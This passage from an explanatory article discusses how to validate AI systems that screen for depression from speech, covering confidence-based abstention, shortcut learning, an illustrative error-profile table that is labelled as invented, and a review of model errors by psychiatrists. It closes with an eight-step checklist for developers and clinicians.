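The source of the confidence score also matters. When Moon and colleagues asked the model to state its own confidence, performance got worse when they kept only the cases with the highest stated confidence. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the general point that a decision to abstain is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate behind it.

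Good uncertainty estimates seem possible. *EviDep* (2026) estimates the severity of depression from several kinds of data, and its average error was 4.95 points larger in the most uncertain quarter of cases than in the least uncertain quarter. Removing uncertain cases also reduced the error more than removing cases at random. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) uses the same comparison.

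A model that relies on a shortcut, such as a refrigerator's hum, could still be 99% confident in its prediction for the next person whose recording contains that hum. Developers therefore need to check confidence scores on recordings from the clinic that will use them.

### A record of typical mistakes

Deng and colleagues want clinicians to have an error profile for a system before using it, but they haven't yet drawn one up. The table shows what one might look like for their 2025 model. It divides the model's 73 depressed and 69 normal speakers by how loudly they spoke. The totals match the earlier counts, but the division by loudness is invented.

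| Speakers | Depressed, flagged | Normal, flagged | Share of flags that would be right in screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter | 42 of 44 | 20 of 35 | 8% |
| Louder | 18 of 29 | 8 of 34 | 12% |

The last column assumes that 5% of each group is depressed. With this profile, a nurse should trust a flag less when the patient speaks quietly, because the model flags most quiet people whether or not they are depressed. The attention map might lead her to trust the flag more, because it would highlight quiet speech, which she would recognise as a sign of depression.

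A real profile would also cover age, sex, accent, microphone and other illnesses, which takes a lot of data. Estevez and colleagues compared their best system's errors with those from always giving the more common label. The system made 64% as many errors for women and 40% as many for men. But the test set had only 24 women and 30 men, which the researchers warn is too few to rule out chance.

Reviewing individual errors can also help. Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 confident errors by a version of DepressLLM that also writes explanations. Both agreed with the model rather than the PHQ-9 score in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four. Moon and colleagues suggest that confident predictions may sometimes reflect clinical reality better than the questionnaire does.

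The psychiatrists judged the same transcripts as the model and didn't interview anyone. Their criticisms are more useful than their agreement. They noted that the model gave too much weight to past events and didn't always recognise when a transcript contained too little information. In one case, a participant talked about a son who had died. The psychiatrists accepted the "depressed" label, but according to a comment on the case, distressing words were to be expected and the model's confidence was too high. A nurse who knew about this weakness would ask a bereaved patient about their present mood before accepting a flag.

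### Combining the checks

Developers should do the first four steps before a clinic uses the program, and repeat them whenever they retrain it. Clinicians do the rest for each patient.

1. **Developer:** Compare the predictions with diagnostic interviews of new patients from the kind of clinic that will use the program. Compare its accuracy with that of the PHQ-8 and a short points score, and stop if it offers no advantage in accuracy or time.
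2. **Developer:** Look for shortcuts by training on silence and, where there is an interviewer, on the interviewer's speech alone.
3. **Developer:** Test the attention maps by removing highlighted input and a matched random selection. Leave the maps out if they fail.
4. **Developer:** Publish an error profile. Choose a confidence level below which the program returns no label, and report how many patients that leaves.
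5. **Clinician:** Check that the patient and the recording resemble those in the developer's tests. If they don't, or if the program returns no label, assess the patient without it.
6. **Clinician:** Ask the patient to fill in the PHQ-8 before looking at the map, so that the highlights don't influence how anyone explains the questions.
7. **Clinician:** Play the highlighted sentences with some of the conversation around them. Check who is speaking, about whom and about what period, and note what to ask.
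8. **Clinician:** Interview the patient about the highlighted complaints and the symptoms that the map didn't highlight, and base the decision on the answers. Do the same for a random sample of unflagged patients, and send the results to the developer.
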